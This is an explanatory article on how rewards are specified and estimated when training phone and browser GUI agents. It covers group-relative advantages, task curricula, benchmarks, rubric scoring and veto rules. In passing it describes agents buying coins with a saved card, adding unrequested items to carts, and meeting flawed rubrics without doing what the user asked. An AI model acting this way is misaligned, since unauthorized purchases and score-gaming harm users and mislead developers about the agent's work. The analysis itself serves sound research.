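# Reward specification and reward modelling for GUI agents with large consumer user bases

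## What a GUI agent is and how a reward trains it

A GUI agent is an AI model that completes a request by reading screens and tapping, clicking, typing and swiping on them. GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning the buttons, lists and text fields through which people use an app. Because the agent uses the same interface, the app's maker does not have to build a separate one for it, and in principle one agent can work in any app that a person can use. Consumer versions now run on phones and in browsers, where people use them to fill shopping carts, book restaurant tables and compare fares.

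Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. What users and the developer want from the agent can shape this part of the training only through the reward.

### One request, step by step

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi's account of its own agent, gives the example of searching for an item on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, and adding it to the cart. The agent does this in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Its model receives the request and a screenshot of the phone, say of the home screen, then writes a few lines of reasoning and one action, such as a tap on the Taobao icon. A separate program, the executor, sends that tap to the phone, waits for the app to respond and captures the new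 screen. The new screenshot shows Taobao's front page, so the model's next action is a tap on the search field. On later turns it types the item's name, picks a listing and taps the add-to-cart button. The loop stops when the task succeeds or fails, or when the agent reaches a step limit.

A trajectory is the full record of one such attempt, including the instruction, every screen and every action. At each step, Xiaomi's agent uses only the instruction, the current screen and its own responses from the last few steps.

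The agent also never sees the whole situation. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a partially observable decision process, in which the screen shows only part of the underlying state (the account, the shop's database, the network). A little "1" on the cart icon is good but not conclusive evidence that the shop's server holds the item. Anyone who scores the attempt from screenshots has the same limited view.

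### Who offers such agents at the end of 2026

Google's Gemini Intelligence is the closest match to the loop above. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* reported at the launch in May 2026 that Google had spent five months fine-tuning the agent to navigate popular phone apps. In one of Google's examples, the agent reads a class syllabus in Gmail and puts the books in a shopping cart. In November, Thirumalai's *Gemini Intelligence* (2026) announced the extension to Google's Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27. Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* adds Samsung's S26 series and folding phones, and lists India, the UK and Japan as new countries with task automation. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Task Automation arriva a 134 app, da Uber a Excel* counts 134 apps in Android's code, up from six at the debut, but a listed app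 may not be fully supported. For example, the automation cannot yet edit a Word document.

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had the Gemini agent compare Uber fares to the airport, put groceries in a cart and repeat an old coffee order. Singh had to grant permission for each app, and Gemini left the payment to him. Gemini reaches Gmail, Sheets and Spotify through connectors, which link directly to the service behind the app without using the screen, so those tasks don't count as GUI work.

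Meta presented its agent, Muse, in *Introducing Muse* (2026) on 8 September. In October, when only the US and Canada had access, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people had started using it, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the same call, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, around 25% of users engage with it daily, and shopping is the most common use. The 10 million include people who have only linked their email or calendar, so the number whose agent has operated a web page must be lower, by an unknown amount.

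Muse runs on a virtual machine, a rented computer in a data centre, and does not touch the owner's phone screen. Anthropic's Claude Duet also runs on a virtual machine, and subscribers on plans from about $20 a month can join its waitlist, according to Grush (2026) in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*. OpenAI's equivalent is dots, a ChatGPT feature with its own computer and web browser, which costs $100 a month according to The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*. ChatGPT may move onto the phone itself. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found text in unfinished code that asks for permission to place calls, send messages and read the screen, but this is not yet a product. Apple's revamped Siri still lacks many of Muse's abilities, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and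 Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

Phone makers are also building agents, and two have published reports on how they do it. Xiaomi published its report in June 2026, and the Chinese phone maker vivo published *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) in September. Xiaomi collects failed attempts from production logs and limited releases, which suggests that real customers already use some version of its agent. The two reports give far more detail about training than the consumer launches do, so much of what follows relies on them.

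### Learning from demonstrations, then from scores

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects successful trajectories from human annotators or a stronger agent, then trains the model to reproduce the recorded response at each step, given the instruction, the recent history and the current screen. This teaches the model the basics of using apps and the format for writing its actions.

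Imitation is less reliable on long tasks. Suppose a model errs on 2% of steps, and a mistake doesn't make later steps harder. Over 50 steps, the short end of the range that Hu and colleagues give for GUI tasks, it makes one mistake on average and completes about 36% of attempts without any. But a wrong tap can lead to a screen that no demonstration contains, where another mistake is more likely. Hu and colleagues cite a known result: with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but in the worst case the accumulated loss grows with H²ε. In this example, the worst case is on the order of fifty bad steps instead of one.

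Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the mistakes. Each attempt is called a rollout and yields one trajectory. In this role the model is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action, given the request and what the agent has seen so far. After scoring the rollouts, the training program adjusts the policy so that the actions in higher-scoring rollouts become more probable. No one has to supply the correct action for each screen. The policy can also find a shorter route than the demonstrators took, or a way back from a wrong page that they never visited. Hu and colleagues add the condition that suitable rewards and safe interaction must be available. Both take work to provide for consumer apps.

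### Eight attempts at one task

A score means little without a comparison. A success on a task that the policy nearly always completes carries hardly any news, while a success on one that it nearly always fails is worth a lot. The most common methods for training GUI agents on live interaction, the family around Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), get their comparison by running the same task several times and measuring each rollout against the rest of its group. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *R*, the advantage is

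$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the agent tries the Taobao task eight times. Two rollouts end with the item in the cart and score 1. The other six fail (stuck behind a pop-up, on the wrong listing, or out of steps) and score 0. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = √0.1875 = 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a success gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and a failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the actions in the two successful rollouts and, less sharply, lowers the probability of those in the six failures.

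The same sum for other results:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

A lone success gets the largest push, which is useful if the success was real. The size of the reward doesn't matter. If a success scored 10 instead of 1, every number in the last two columns would stay the same. A penalty applied equally to all eight rollouts also has no effect, because the model learns only from differences within the group.

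This is why the top and bottom rows are empty. When all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the policy has no direction to move in. Eight successes have the same effect. If the policy completes a task with probability *p*, the chance that all eight results agree and the group is wasted is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, or about 10% at *p* = 0.25 and 66% at *p* = 0.05. At Xiaomi and vivo, these wasted rollouts tie up physical phones, of which each company runs hundreds.

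Xiaomi and vivo both work around this problem. When Xiaomi trains on single responses, it discards groups with identical rewards. When it trains on whole tasks, it estimates success rates beforehand and uses them to sample tasks, moving from easier to harder ones as training goes on. vivo updates its pool of tasks after each round. It removes tasks that the agent always completes and keeps those with mixed results. It also takes tasks that the agent always fails out of reinforcement learning, so that their failed trajectories can be corrected and used as demonstrations for SFT.

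The score in the Taobao example is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end for the whole trajectory. Every action in the trajectory therefore gets the same advantage. If a failed rollout opened the right app and searched for the right words but then tapped the wrong listing, the good search and the bad tap both get −0.58, so training discourages them equally. Good searches also appear in successful rollouts, so this partly evens out over many groups, but that takes a lot of rollouts. The alternative is a step reward, which scores a single action and can therefore penalize the tap without penalizing the search. It requires a way to tell a good tap from a bad one before the task is over.

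### Deciding what should score well, and estimating it

The formula works with any rewards the developer supplies, and producing them takes two kinds of work. Reward specification means deciding which outcomes and behaviour should score well or badly. Reward modelling means estimating that score for a trajectory when no exact check exists, for instance by having another model look at the screenshots.

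A mistake from Singh's test shows why it helps to distinguish the specification of success from the estimate of whether an attempt met it. Le Goff recounts in *Pixel 10* that Singh wanted one coffee from an old order and Gemini put the whole order in the cart. If a developer had specified success as "the coffee is in the cart", the attempt would score 1, and a more accurate checker would give the same score. If the developer had instead written "the coffee and nothing else", but the judging model saw only a final screenshot of the top of the cart, the specification would be right and the estimate would be wrong. A program that reads the full contents of the cart would fix the second error but not the first.

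Specifying a reward also involves choosing whose wishes count, and better estimation cannot settle that choice. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A company that earns such a fee has a reason to score completed purchases highly, whether or not it acts on that reason, while the shopper might have preferred to compare prices and buy nothing.

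GUI tasks have an advantage over tasks like essay writing because they leave evidence, such as a changed web address, a filled form or a setting that is now on. Hu and colleagues consider rewards computed from such evidence easier to audit than people's free-form preferences, but they do not assume that these rewards are complete, impossible to game or reliable on every task.

### Why a customer's phone is harder than a benchmark

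Benchmarks are built in a way that avoids much of this difficulty. Xiaomi's agent completes 78.9% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a public set of phone tasks that runs in an emulator (a simulated phone), and 72.0% in RealMobile, Xiaomi's own set of 100 tasks in live apps on physical phones. By contrast, vivo's agent scores higher on real phones, with 84.9 on AndroidWorld and 87.4 on the benchmark that vivo wrote for real phones. The gap between emulator and real-phone scores therefore probably depends as much on who chose the tasks as on where they run.

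Three features of consumer use matter for a reward, though they are hard to measure. First, consumers' requests are vague. One of Xiaomi's test tasks, for example, is a request for a two-day trip from Beijing to Tianjin for a family of five, with no further steps. Second, the right result often depends on private account state, such as past orders, saved addresses or an expired login, which a developer's test account does not share. Third, the apps are live, so they change version and show advertisements and captchas. Many also do not run on an emulator, which is why both phone makers train on real devices.

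Customers' requests also come without criteria for judging whether the agent succeeded. For each RealMobile task, experts defined the sub-goals and disqualifying errors in advance, then tested their rules on sample trajectories until the rules' verdicts closely matched their own. A customer who asks for the same coffee as last time provides only the request, and may be the only person who can tell whether the cart is right.

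## Turning user requests into training tasks

Users' requests don't come with success criteria or a phone in a suitable state for the agent to practise on, so developers write many of the training tasks themselves. They try to write tasks that resemble real requests but can still be run and checked.

### Building requests from an app's functions

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes one method for common requests and another for rarer ones. For common requests, Xiaomi lists the functions that the agent must perform reliably in each app, such as changing the autoplay setting in a video app or adding an item to the cart in a shopping app. It uses real user requests to find several ways of asking for each function. Annotators then demonstrate several routes to the same result.

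These demonstrations usually begin at the phone's home screen, but customers call the agent from whatever page they are on. Xiaomi reports, without giving figures, that a model trained only on home-screen starts performs poorly from other pages. The company therefore makes new tasks from the old recordings. Some start partway through a recording, as if the user had already done part of the job. Others start on an unrelated page of the right app, or on a similar-looking page of the wrong app. Each new task keeps the original request but requires a different first action.

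For rarer requests, Xiaomi needs to know everything an app can do, so annotators build a function tree. They start at the app's main entries, list each function that could matter to a user, open its page and repeat, up to five levels deep. For each function, they record its name, an example request and the page. The tree shows how to reach each function, and Xiaomi can measure how much of the tree the training requests cover.

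According to Xiaomi's analysis of user behaviour, most people ask for something that takes several related functions rather than a single menu function, and requests that combine random functions from the tree look artificial. Xiaomi therefore groups functions that serve a common motive into "behavior buckets". For Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for lifestyle posts and shopping, one bucket covers exploring the neighbourhood (filtering posts by distance, finding exhibitions and weekend trips) and another covers orders, refunds and coupons. The generator draws a bucket, then fills in particular items, filters and pages. One Taobao request made this way is to find popular, well-reviewed Bluetooth earphones under 1,000 yuan, compare their battery life, and add the pair with the longest battery life to the cart.

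Some buckets span two apps. The agent might take a trending topic from Weibo, a social network, and look for a longer explanation on the video site Bilibili. It might compare a film's reception on both apps, or do a separate errand in each that serves the same purpose. A language model first discards pairs of apps that people are unlikely to use together. Because the buckets come from common motives, they miss many obscure functions, so Xiaomi also draws some requests directly from the tree.

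A language-model judge then scores every candidate for realism, completability and complexity. A realistic request sounds like one a real user would make, and a completable one can run on Xiaomi's devices under an "unambiguous success criterion". The pipeline drops candidates that score too low on either, and uses the complexity score only to help balance the mix. Another pass rewrites the remaining requests in more natural language, and the last step tags each one with the functions it uses. The realism score is one model's judgment, and Xiaomi doesn't publish a comparison between the remaining requests and its logs. It also doesn't publish the share of candidates that the judge rejects.

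Xiaomi presents this pipeline mainly as a source of demonstrations, and its supervised stage uses about 120,000 trajectories in all. Its reinforcement learning on whole tasks uses only several thousand, and the report does not explain how Xiaomi chose them. A clear success criterion matters even more for reinforcement learning, because every attempt needs a score.

### Starting from what the model lacks

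The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2026, describes a more automated method, in which strong models build the function tree instead of human annotators, as at Xiaomi. The tree covers knowledge of each app. A separate capability profile lists abilities that carry over between apps, such as keeping track of a long task, obeying exact constraints, reasoning about numbers and dates, and recovering from errors. The generator writes tasks that require chosen combinations of app knowledge and these abilities. For example, a task might require the agent to find the coupon page of a shopping app and work out which coupon expires first.

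After each round of training, an analysis agent reads the failed attempts and attributes them to causes such as missing app knowledge or a violated constraint. The next batch of tasks targets the most common and most consequential weaknesses. This focuses training on what the model does poorly, but that may include things users rarely request. Xiaomi's buckets are based more on users' motives and less on the model's current failures.

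For simulated phones, Alibaba also creates the phone's contents before the request, reversing the usual order. In its example, the phone belongs to a computer science PhD student about to submit a paper, and its emails, photos, files, calendar entries and social media posts fit together. A language model then writes tasks for that phone, and another discards those that are infeasible or inconsistent with its contents. Because the contents come first, a request like "order the same coffee as last time" has an order history to refer to. This process produces about 10,000 tasks, each with a program that checks the outcome.

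Such a program can't inspect the internal state of a commercial app on a physical phone. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the real-phone tasks by hand in *ClawGUI*, an open-source system for training GUI agents, to make sure each task can be carried out and checked. A request that nobody knows how to check is unlikely to become a training task, whether people or models write the tasks.

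### Choosing tasks the model sometimes completes

A large pool still contains many tasks that are useless at a given moment, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail gives no training signal. A curriculum is a rule for choosing tasks as the model improves. Xiaomi keeps a running estimate *s* of the success rate on each task and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\alpha \log s + \beta \log(1-s)}{\eta}$$

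It then turns the scores into sampling probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. Xiaomi sets η to 1, so exponentiating cancels the logarithms and leaves a probability proportional to $s^{\alpha}(1-s)^{\beta}$. This is zero when *s* is 0 or 1 and highest at *s* = α/(α + β). During training, α falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and β rises from 1.0 to 2.0, so the success rate at which a task is most likely to be sampled falls from 60% to 20%.

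The table gives the sampling weight relative to the favourite and the chance that all 16 attempts in a group (Xiaomi's group size) end the same way.

| Success rate | Weight at the start | Weight at the end | Chance of no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.71 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.62 | below 0.01% |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.03 | 19% |

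Late in training, Xiaomi accepts many wasted groups on hard tasks in exchange for an occasional success. A lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87.

This formula would never select a task with an estimated success rate of zero, even if the model had since learned to do it. Alibaba avoids this by using two pools. Tasks with intermediate success rates go in the active pool and get the full number of attempts. Tasks the model can't yet do go in a monitoring pool, where they get a few attempts each and move to the active pool once an attempt succeeds. Alibaba also tracks performance on mastered tasks and brings them back if it drops.

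Neither curriculum, as described, accounts for how often customers make a request. A daily errand and a once-a-year settings change get the same weight if the model completes them equally often. A faulty check can also make a bad task look ideal for training. If a judge accepts about half of all attempts at a vague request, more or less at random, the measured success rate is about 50%. Xiaomi's formula then gives the task nearly the highest weight early in training, although the scores contain no information about what the user wanted.

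### What happens to vague requests

Requiring a clear success criterion skews the task pool, because it filters out many of the requests for which users want the agent to use its judgement. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of every 100 customer requests are clear and 60 are vague, and that the filter keeps 90% of the clear ones and 10% of the vague ones. The pool then has 36 clear and 6 vague requests, so the vague share falls from 60% to 14%. If training raises success on clear requests from 60% to 90% and leaves vague ones at 30%, the developer measures an improvement from 56% to 81% on the pool, while success across all customer requests rises only from 42% to 54%.

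Neither Xiaomi nor Alibaba publishes a count of how many real requests are vague, and the public evidence is indirect. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to observing everyday use. For a month, 95 people in China recorded in one sentence each thing they wanted to do on their own phones, then did it while an app logged the screens and actions. This produced 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, with an average of 11.1 steps. Xiaomi's training data covers 100 popular phone apps, and Alibaba's real-phone system covers more than 150. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier datasets took their instructions from researchers or language models, which makes it doubtful that they reflect what people want. But their own participants were describing tasks they were about to do themselves. Someone who has to delegate a task might explain more, or delegate a different task.

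Researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun start from the apps that people use most. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) introduced their benchmark AndroidDaily, with 235 complete tasks, arguing that existing tests favoured productivity and utility apps over food delivery, ride-hailing and short videos. For a larger version, described in *AndroidDaily* (2026), Sui, Huang and colleagues wrote 350 tasks for 94 apps, with more tasks for the more popular apps. Of these tasks, 22% are plain operations such as buying, booking or changing a setting. Almost half involve finding information and making a decision, and the rest involve creating or communicating something. The researchers call most of their instructions "open-ended and underspecified", such as "Help me find a place to take the kids on the weekend." They wrote the requests themselves, so the proportions reflect their view of daily use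 rather than measured usage.

Training on clear requests can affect how an agent handles vague ones, even if vague requests turn out to be a minority. When a request already contains everything the agent needs, asking a question gains nothing and uses up a step, so an agent that practises only on such requests has little reason to learn when to ask. Xiaomi's agent has an action for asking the user, but its instructions also list ambiguity among the reasons for giving up on a task. Alibaba lists its own asking action among the rare but important actions that its model fails to use; the model often taps something instead. That fits the argument but doesn't prove that the task pool is the cause.

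*AmbiBench* (2026) tested phone agents on requests at four levels of clarity. One agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of the detailed requests and none of the ambiguous ones. An agent that cannot ask questions has to guess what the user left out. Some agents guessed only part of the requirements and produced plausible but wrong results. Fairy had weaker basic skills but could ask questions. It completed 26.2% of the requests with missing details and beat stronger agents on ambiguous tasks.

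Vague requests can still be used as scored tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) takes a fully specified task, makes versions with missing or ambiguous details, and scores them all against the original. It records explicit questions to the user separately and accepts that waiting for a necessary answer can be correct while the task is unfinished. Training on such tasks also requires someone to answer the agent's questions, and Alibaba's real-phone system includes a simulated user who can supply missing information. This works when the user has a definite answer in mind and left it out, but a parent looking for a weekend outing may not have one.

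Sui and colleagues instead write a guideline for each open-ended request, listing what the agent must do, what a good result looks like and what it must avoid. They argue that this removes the ambiguity. It does for the scorer, but only because someone other than the parent has chosen one reading of the request. The resulting scores don't measure whether the families would have liked the outing, though agents can get very good at meeting the guidelines. The best model in the researchers' own test in May 2026 completed 62.0% of the tasks, and in July Alibaba reported 97.5% for its agent.

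Information about the user would help, but agents do not yet use it well. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) gave agents user profiles and activity logs on a simulated phone, and even the strongest agents did far worse on personalized decisions than on explicit instructions. They could often navigate the apps but had trouble deciding what to do for a particular user.

### One request on many people's screens

Even a clear request is a different task on each phone. Each user who asks an agent to "open the gardening post I saved" has a different list of saved posts, so the right post may be in a different place on the screen or several swipes away. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), Park, Shim and Gong studied how much this matters.

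The researchers first ran six open-source models on 103,199 recorded steps from the FingerTip 20K logs, which came from 12,016 episodes by 83 users in 102 apps. At each step, the model received the recorded screen and predicted the person's action. The researchers grouped consecutive steps on the same screen into segments and counted a segment as a success only if every action in it was right. They treated any label that appeared for just one user of an app as user-specific, including numbers and times, and 86% of the segments contained at least one. Success was 4.88 percentage points lower on average in these segments than in the rest, but the comparison is loose because the tasks, apps and segment lengths also differed.

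In a controlled experiment, Park and colleagues built ten synthetic users and filled ten simulated apps with posts, songs, chats and payments that matched each user's interests. Each user got 120 tasks, for a total of 1,200. Some tasks had the same target for everyone, while others had a target from the user's own content. The request named the target in half of the tasks and only described it in the other half.

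The six agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average. Success was 59.3% when the request named the target and 40.7% when it described the target. Average success across the agents ranged from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. Some of that gap is probably chance. If each user's 720 runs were independent and had a 50% chance of success, the best and worst of ten identical users would still differ by almost six points on average. The gap was 6.9 points for shared targets and 13.6 points for personal ones, with 360 runs per user in each case, so the evidence for a real difference between users is stronger for personal content.

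Depending on the agent, only 16.7% to 25.8% of requests succeeded for all ten users. These rates are low for a product with millions of customers, but they reflect both differences between users and the agent's ordinary unreliability. An agent that completes a request 90% of the time for each user would succeed for all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

All six agents also reached fewer subgoals on screens with user-specific content, by 12.1 points on average. The personal content may not be the only cause, since choosing one item from a long list may be harder than tapping a standard menu button. But the agents' mistakes are consistent with it being a cause. They opened a similarly titled post before scrolling far enough to see the right one, or picked the wrong video when the right one was already visible.

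The researchers then made the differences between users part of the training signal. They ran the same request twice for each of two users and compared all four attempts on the subgoals that involve user-specific screens. Suppose both attempts reach a subgoal for the first user and both fail for the second. Scoring all four together gives the successful attempts +1 and the failed ones −1 for that subgoal, whereas scoring each user's pair separately would give no signal because its two results agree. This reinforces what worked on the first user's screen, but it doesn't show the model what it should have done on the second user's.

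On ten users not seen in training, overall success rose to 64.5%, from 55.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and the share of requests that succeeded for all ten rose from 20.0% to 27.5%. Supervised fine-tuning alone had raised overall success but slightly lowered that share. Training on eight users instead of one improved overall success by 8.6 to 9.7 points, so varied accounts seem worth the extra effort. The users were synthetic and the apps simulated, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real accounts.

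### High scores on AndroidWorld, low scores on RealMobile

Xiaomi's comparison of benchmarks indicates how badly a task pool can misrepresent customers' phones. It includes RealMobile's ten basic tasks, such as switching on autoplay, only one of which involves more than one app.

| Model | AndroidWorld | RealMobile | RealMobile, basic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 21.0% | 40% |
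| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 33.0% | 50% |
| Step-GUI-8B | 67.7% | 15.0% | 20% |
| Seed 1.8 | 70.7% | 65.0% | 70% |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 100% |

UI-Venus, an open-source GUI model, scores 77.6% on AndroidWorld but only 21.0% on RealMobile. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* attributes such drops to training on simulated phones and offline recordings, which lack the logins, pop-ups and payment checks of real apps. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. AndroidWorld uses utilities such as a calendar, a recipe app and a file manager, while RealMobile uses large Chinese commercial apps, and 57% of its tasks involve more than one of them. Longer tasks can't explain the whole drop, because UI-Venus completes only four of RealMobile's ten basic tasks. Simulation can't fully explain it either, because ByteDance's Seed 1.8 loses less than six points. To separate the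 causes, someone would have to run the same tasks in a simulated and a real copy of the same app.

Xiaomi's own score of 72.0% on RealMobile needs the most caution, because Xiaomi built the benchmark and trained its agent on several of the same apps. Its training data also covers the AndroidWorld apps, which may help to explain why the agent does well on both benchmarks. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.0%) and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro (80.0%) score higher on RealMobile, so the benchmark isn't simply rigged in Xiaomi's favour.

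## Deciding what counts as success or failure

RealMobile's scoring rules are a useful place to start, because Xiaomi's experts had to settle in writing what a customer's request leaves unsaid.

### Sub-goals, vetoes and branches

For each task, the experts list three to six sub-goals, which are intermediate results that someone can check. All sub-goals in a task count equally:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{completed sub-goals}}{\text{all sub-goals}}$$

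A veto condition is an error that sets the score to 0 whatever else the agent achieved, such as messaging the wrong contact, deleting the user's data or making an unauthorized payment. A conditional branch lets the agent complete a sub-goal in different ways depending on the state of the account, so it doesn't lose points for something outside its control.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* applies all of this to the request "Give Movie Hurricane's latest video on Bilibili a one-click triple support." Movie Hurricane is a channel, and triple support means liking a video, adding it to one's favourites and giving it a coin, Bilibili's token for tipping creators. The task has four sub-goals:

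1. Open Bilibili, go to the channel's page and find its latest video.
2. Like the video.
3. Add it to the favourites.
4. If the account has coins, give the video one. If it has none, confirm that the page shows the coin step as not completed.

The score drops to 0 if the agent tops up the account, pays for a tip or gives several coins without the user's explicit authorization. It also drops to 0 if the agent acts on any other video. Here is how three invented attempts would score:

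| Attempt | Sub-goals completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The account has no coins. The agent likes and favourites the video, tries to give a coin, sees that it can't and stops. | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The account has coins. The agent finds and likes the video, then stops. | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| The account has no coins. The agent likes and favourites the video, buys coins with a saved card and gives one. | 4 of 4, but vetoed | 0 |

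Only the attempt that buys coins gives the video all three kinds of support. It scores 0 because the user never agreed to pay for the coins.

Small differences in wording can reverse a score. Xiaomi's list of vetoes forbids giving *several* coins without authorization, but its explanation of the list forbids giving *any*. If the account has coins and the agent gives one, it scores 1 under the first wording. Under the second, the score depends on whether asking for triple support already authorizes the coin. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0 for doing what the user asked, even though it would get full marks if the account had no coins.

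The sub-goals can also omit part of what the user asked for. Another RealMobile task asks the agent to find three songs in a rainy-day playlist on Xiaohongshu and add them to the favourites in QQ Music, a music app. The four listed sub-goals are finding the playlist, opening QQ Music, searching for three songs there, and having searched for the right three. None of them requires adding the songs to the favourites, so an agent could search for all three, add none and still score 1. The sub-goals are also weighted equally, so opening QQ Music adds as much to the score as finding the playlist.

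### The family trip

Unlike the Bilibili user, the user who wants a two-day trip from Beijing to Tianjin for a family of five did not name a specific result, so it is hard to say what the sub-goals should be. A scorer that requires a hotel will fail an agent that plans a night at the grandparents' flat, while a scorer that requires only an itinerary will pass an agent that hasn't found a train.

Models that write success criteria often add too many. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges web agents with a rubric, a written list of conditions for one task. Early versions produced "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. The rubric also gave points for ticket information,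 a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent's attempt earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under a rubric without those three items, it earned 5 of 6 points and passed. The model now writes the rubric before it receives the attempt, because otherwise it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done.

Generic criteria can also miss requirements the user stated. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, the user wanted to set the line length in a code editor to 50, but the agent set a related option to 50. In the second, the agent was supposed to add text at the top of a note but put it below the existing content. Judges that checked only for the right number or the right text accepted both attempts.

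Limiting the rubric to stated requirements works well for the concert and the note. For the family trip, the only stated requirements are the route, the dates and the number of people, and a miserable plan could meet all three. Rosset and colleagues count it as a success if the agent asks for the missing information. If the agent guesses instead, the attempt fails when the result doesn't match the user's intent. This definition is sensible, but the scorer has to know the user's intent to apply it.

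### When stopping is success

RealMobile includes nine tasks with goals the agent can't achieve. One is to find a TV series rated 10 out of 10 on Tencent Video, where no such series exists. Another is to find a cycling route from Tiananmen Square to Times Square in New York. The agent succeeds if it recognizes the problem and either stops or moves on to the next part of the request.

But an agent that gives up too early also stops, so the criterion has to cover what the agent did before stopping. Rosset and colleagues accept a report that a business has no online booking if the agent looked through the relevant pages and found none. They reject an answer about the best hockey team in a conference if the agent checked only one of the conference's two divisions. By the same standard, an agent should have to search Tencent Video's ratings before reporting that no series is rated 10.

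Seven more RealMobile tasks, such as "Delete my Weibo account", can be completed, but Xiaomi wants the agent to refuse them because they involve real costs, account changes or irreversible actions. A user who wants to leave Weibo would call that refusal a failure. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent that stops before a binding step succeeds if it lacked permission to take that step and fails if it had permission, so the label would depend on whether the request itself counts as permission.

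Xiaomi's agent completes only 43.8% of these 16 tasks, compared with all ten of RealMobile's basic tasks. The best models in Xiaomi's comparison complete 62.5% of the 16.

### The right answer and an item in the cart

In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, a user wants to compare the shipping costs and delivery times for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone. The agent looks them up but also puts the sensor in the cart. The researchers count an unrequested side effect like this as part of the outcome, and it almost always makes the attempt a failure, even if the comparison is correct.

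A veto list works for side effects that its writer can foresee, such as buying coins, but someone writing a rubric for a shipping comparison is unlikely to think of changes to the cart. Rosset and colleagues go through each attempt a second time, looking only for lasting changes that the user didn't request. This still takes judgement, because most shoppers would be pleased if an agent applied a free coupon at checkout without being asked.

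Side effects are also rare, which makes them hard to train away. The researchers' system found between 2 and 20 per 1,000 attempts, depending on the agent and the benchmark. At a rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no side effects, so the agent could not learn to avoid them by comparing attempts within those groups. At the same rate, a product that handles a million requests a day would still make 10,000 unwanted changes in that time.

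### The wrong sweater

In one RealMobile task, the agent must summarize the colours and fabrics of the "Old Money Style" and then choose a matching sweater on Dewu, a shopping app. A scorer can check the sweater's colour and fabric, but the user may still dislike it.

Rosset and colleagues define a successful outcome as one that a reasonable user would consider done. They acknowledge that users differ. For example, someone who asks for a table through the booking site Resy may or may not accept one through its competitor OpenTable. To get a usable label, they assume that users care most about the main purpose of a request and forgive small inaccuracies, such as $6 instead of $5.95, but not unrequested purchases.

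A single rubric for all users gives the same choice the same label for everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers would keep a beige sweater and the other 40 would keep only a navy one. If the rubric accepts beige and rejects navy, training pushes the agent to choose beige for everyone. Its measured success can reach 100% while 40 shoppers send the sweater back. Giving the agent each shopper's purchase history wouldn't help, because the reward would still penalize it for choosing navy.

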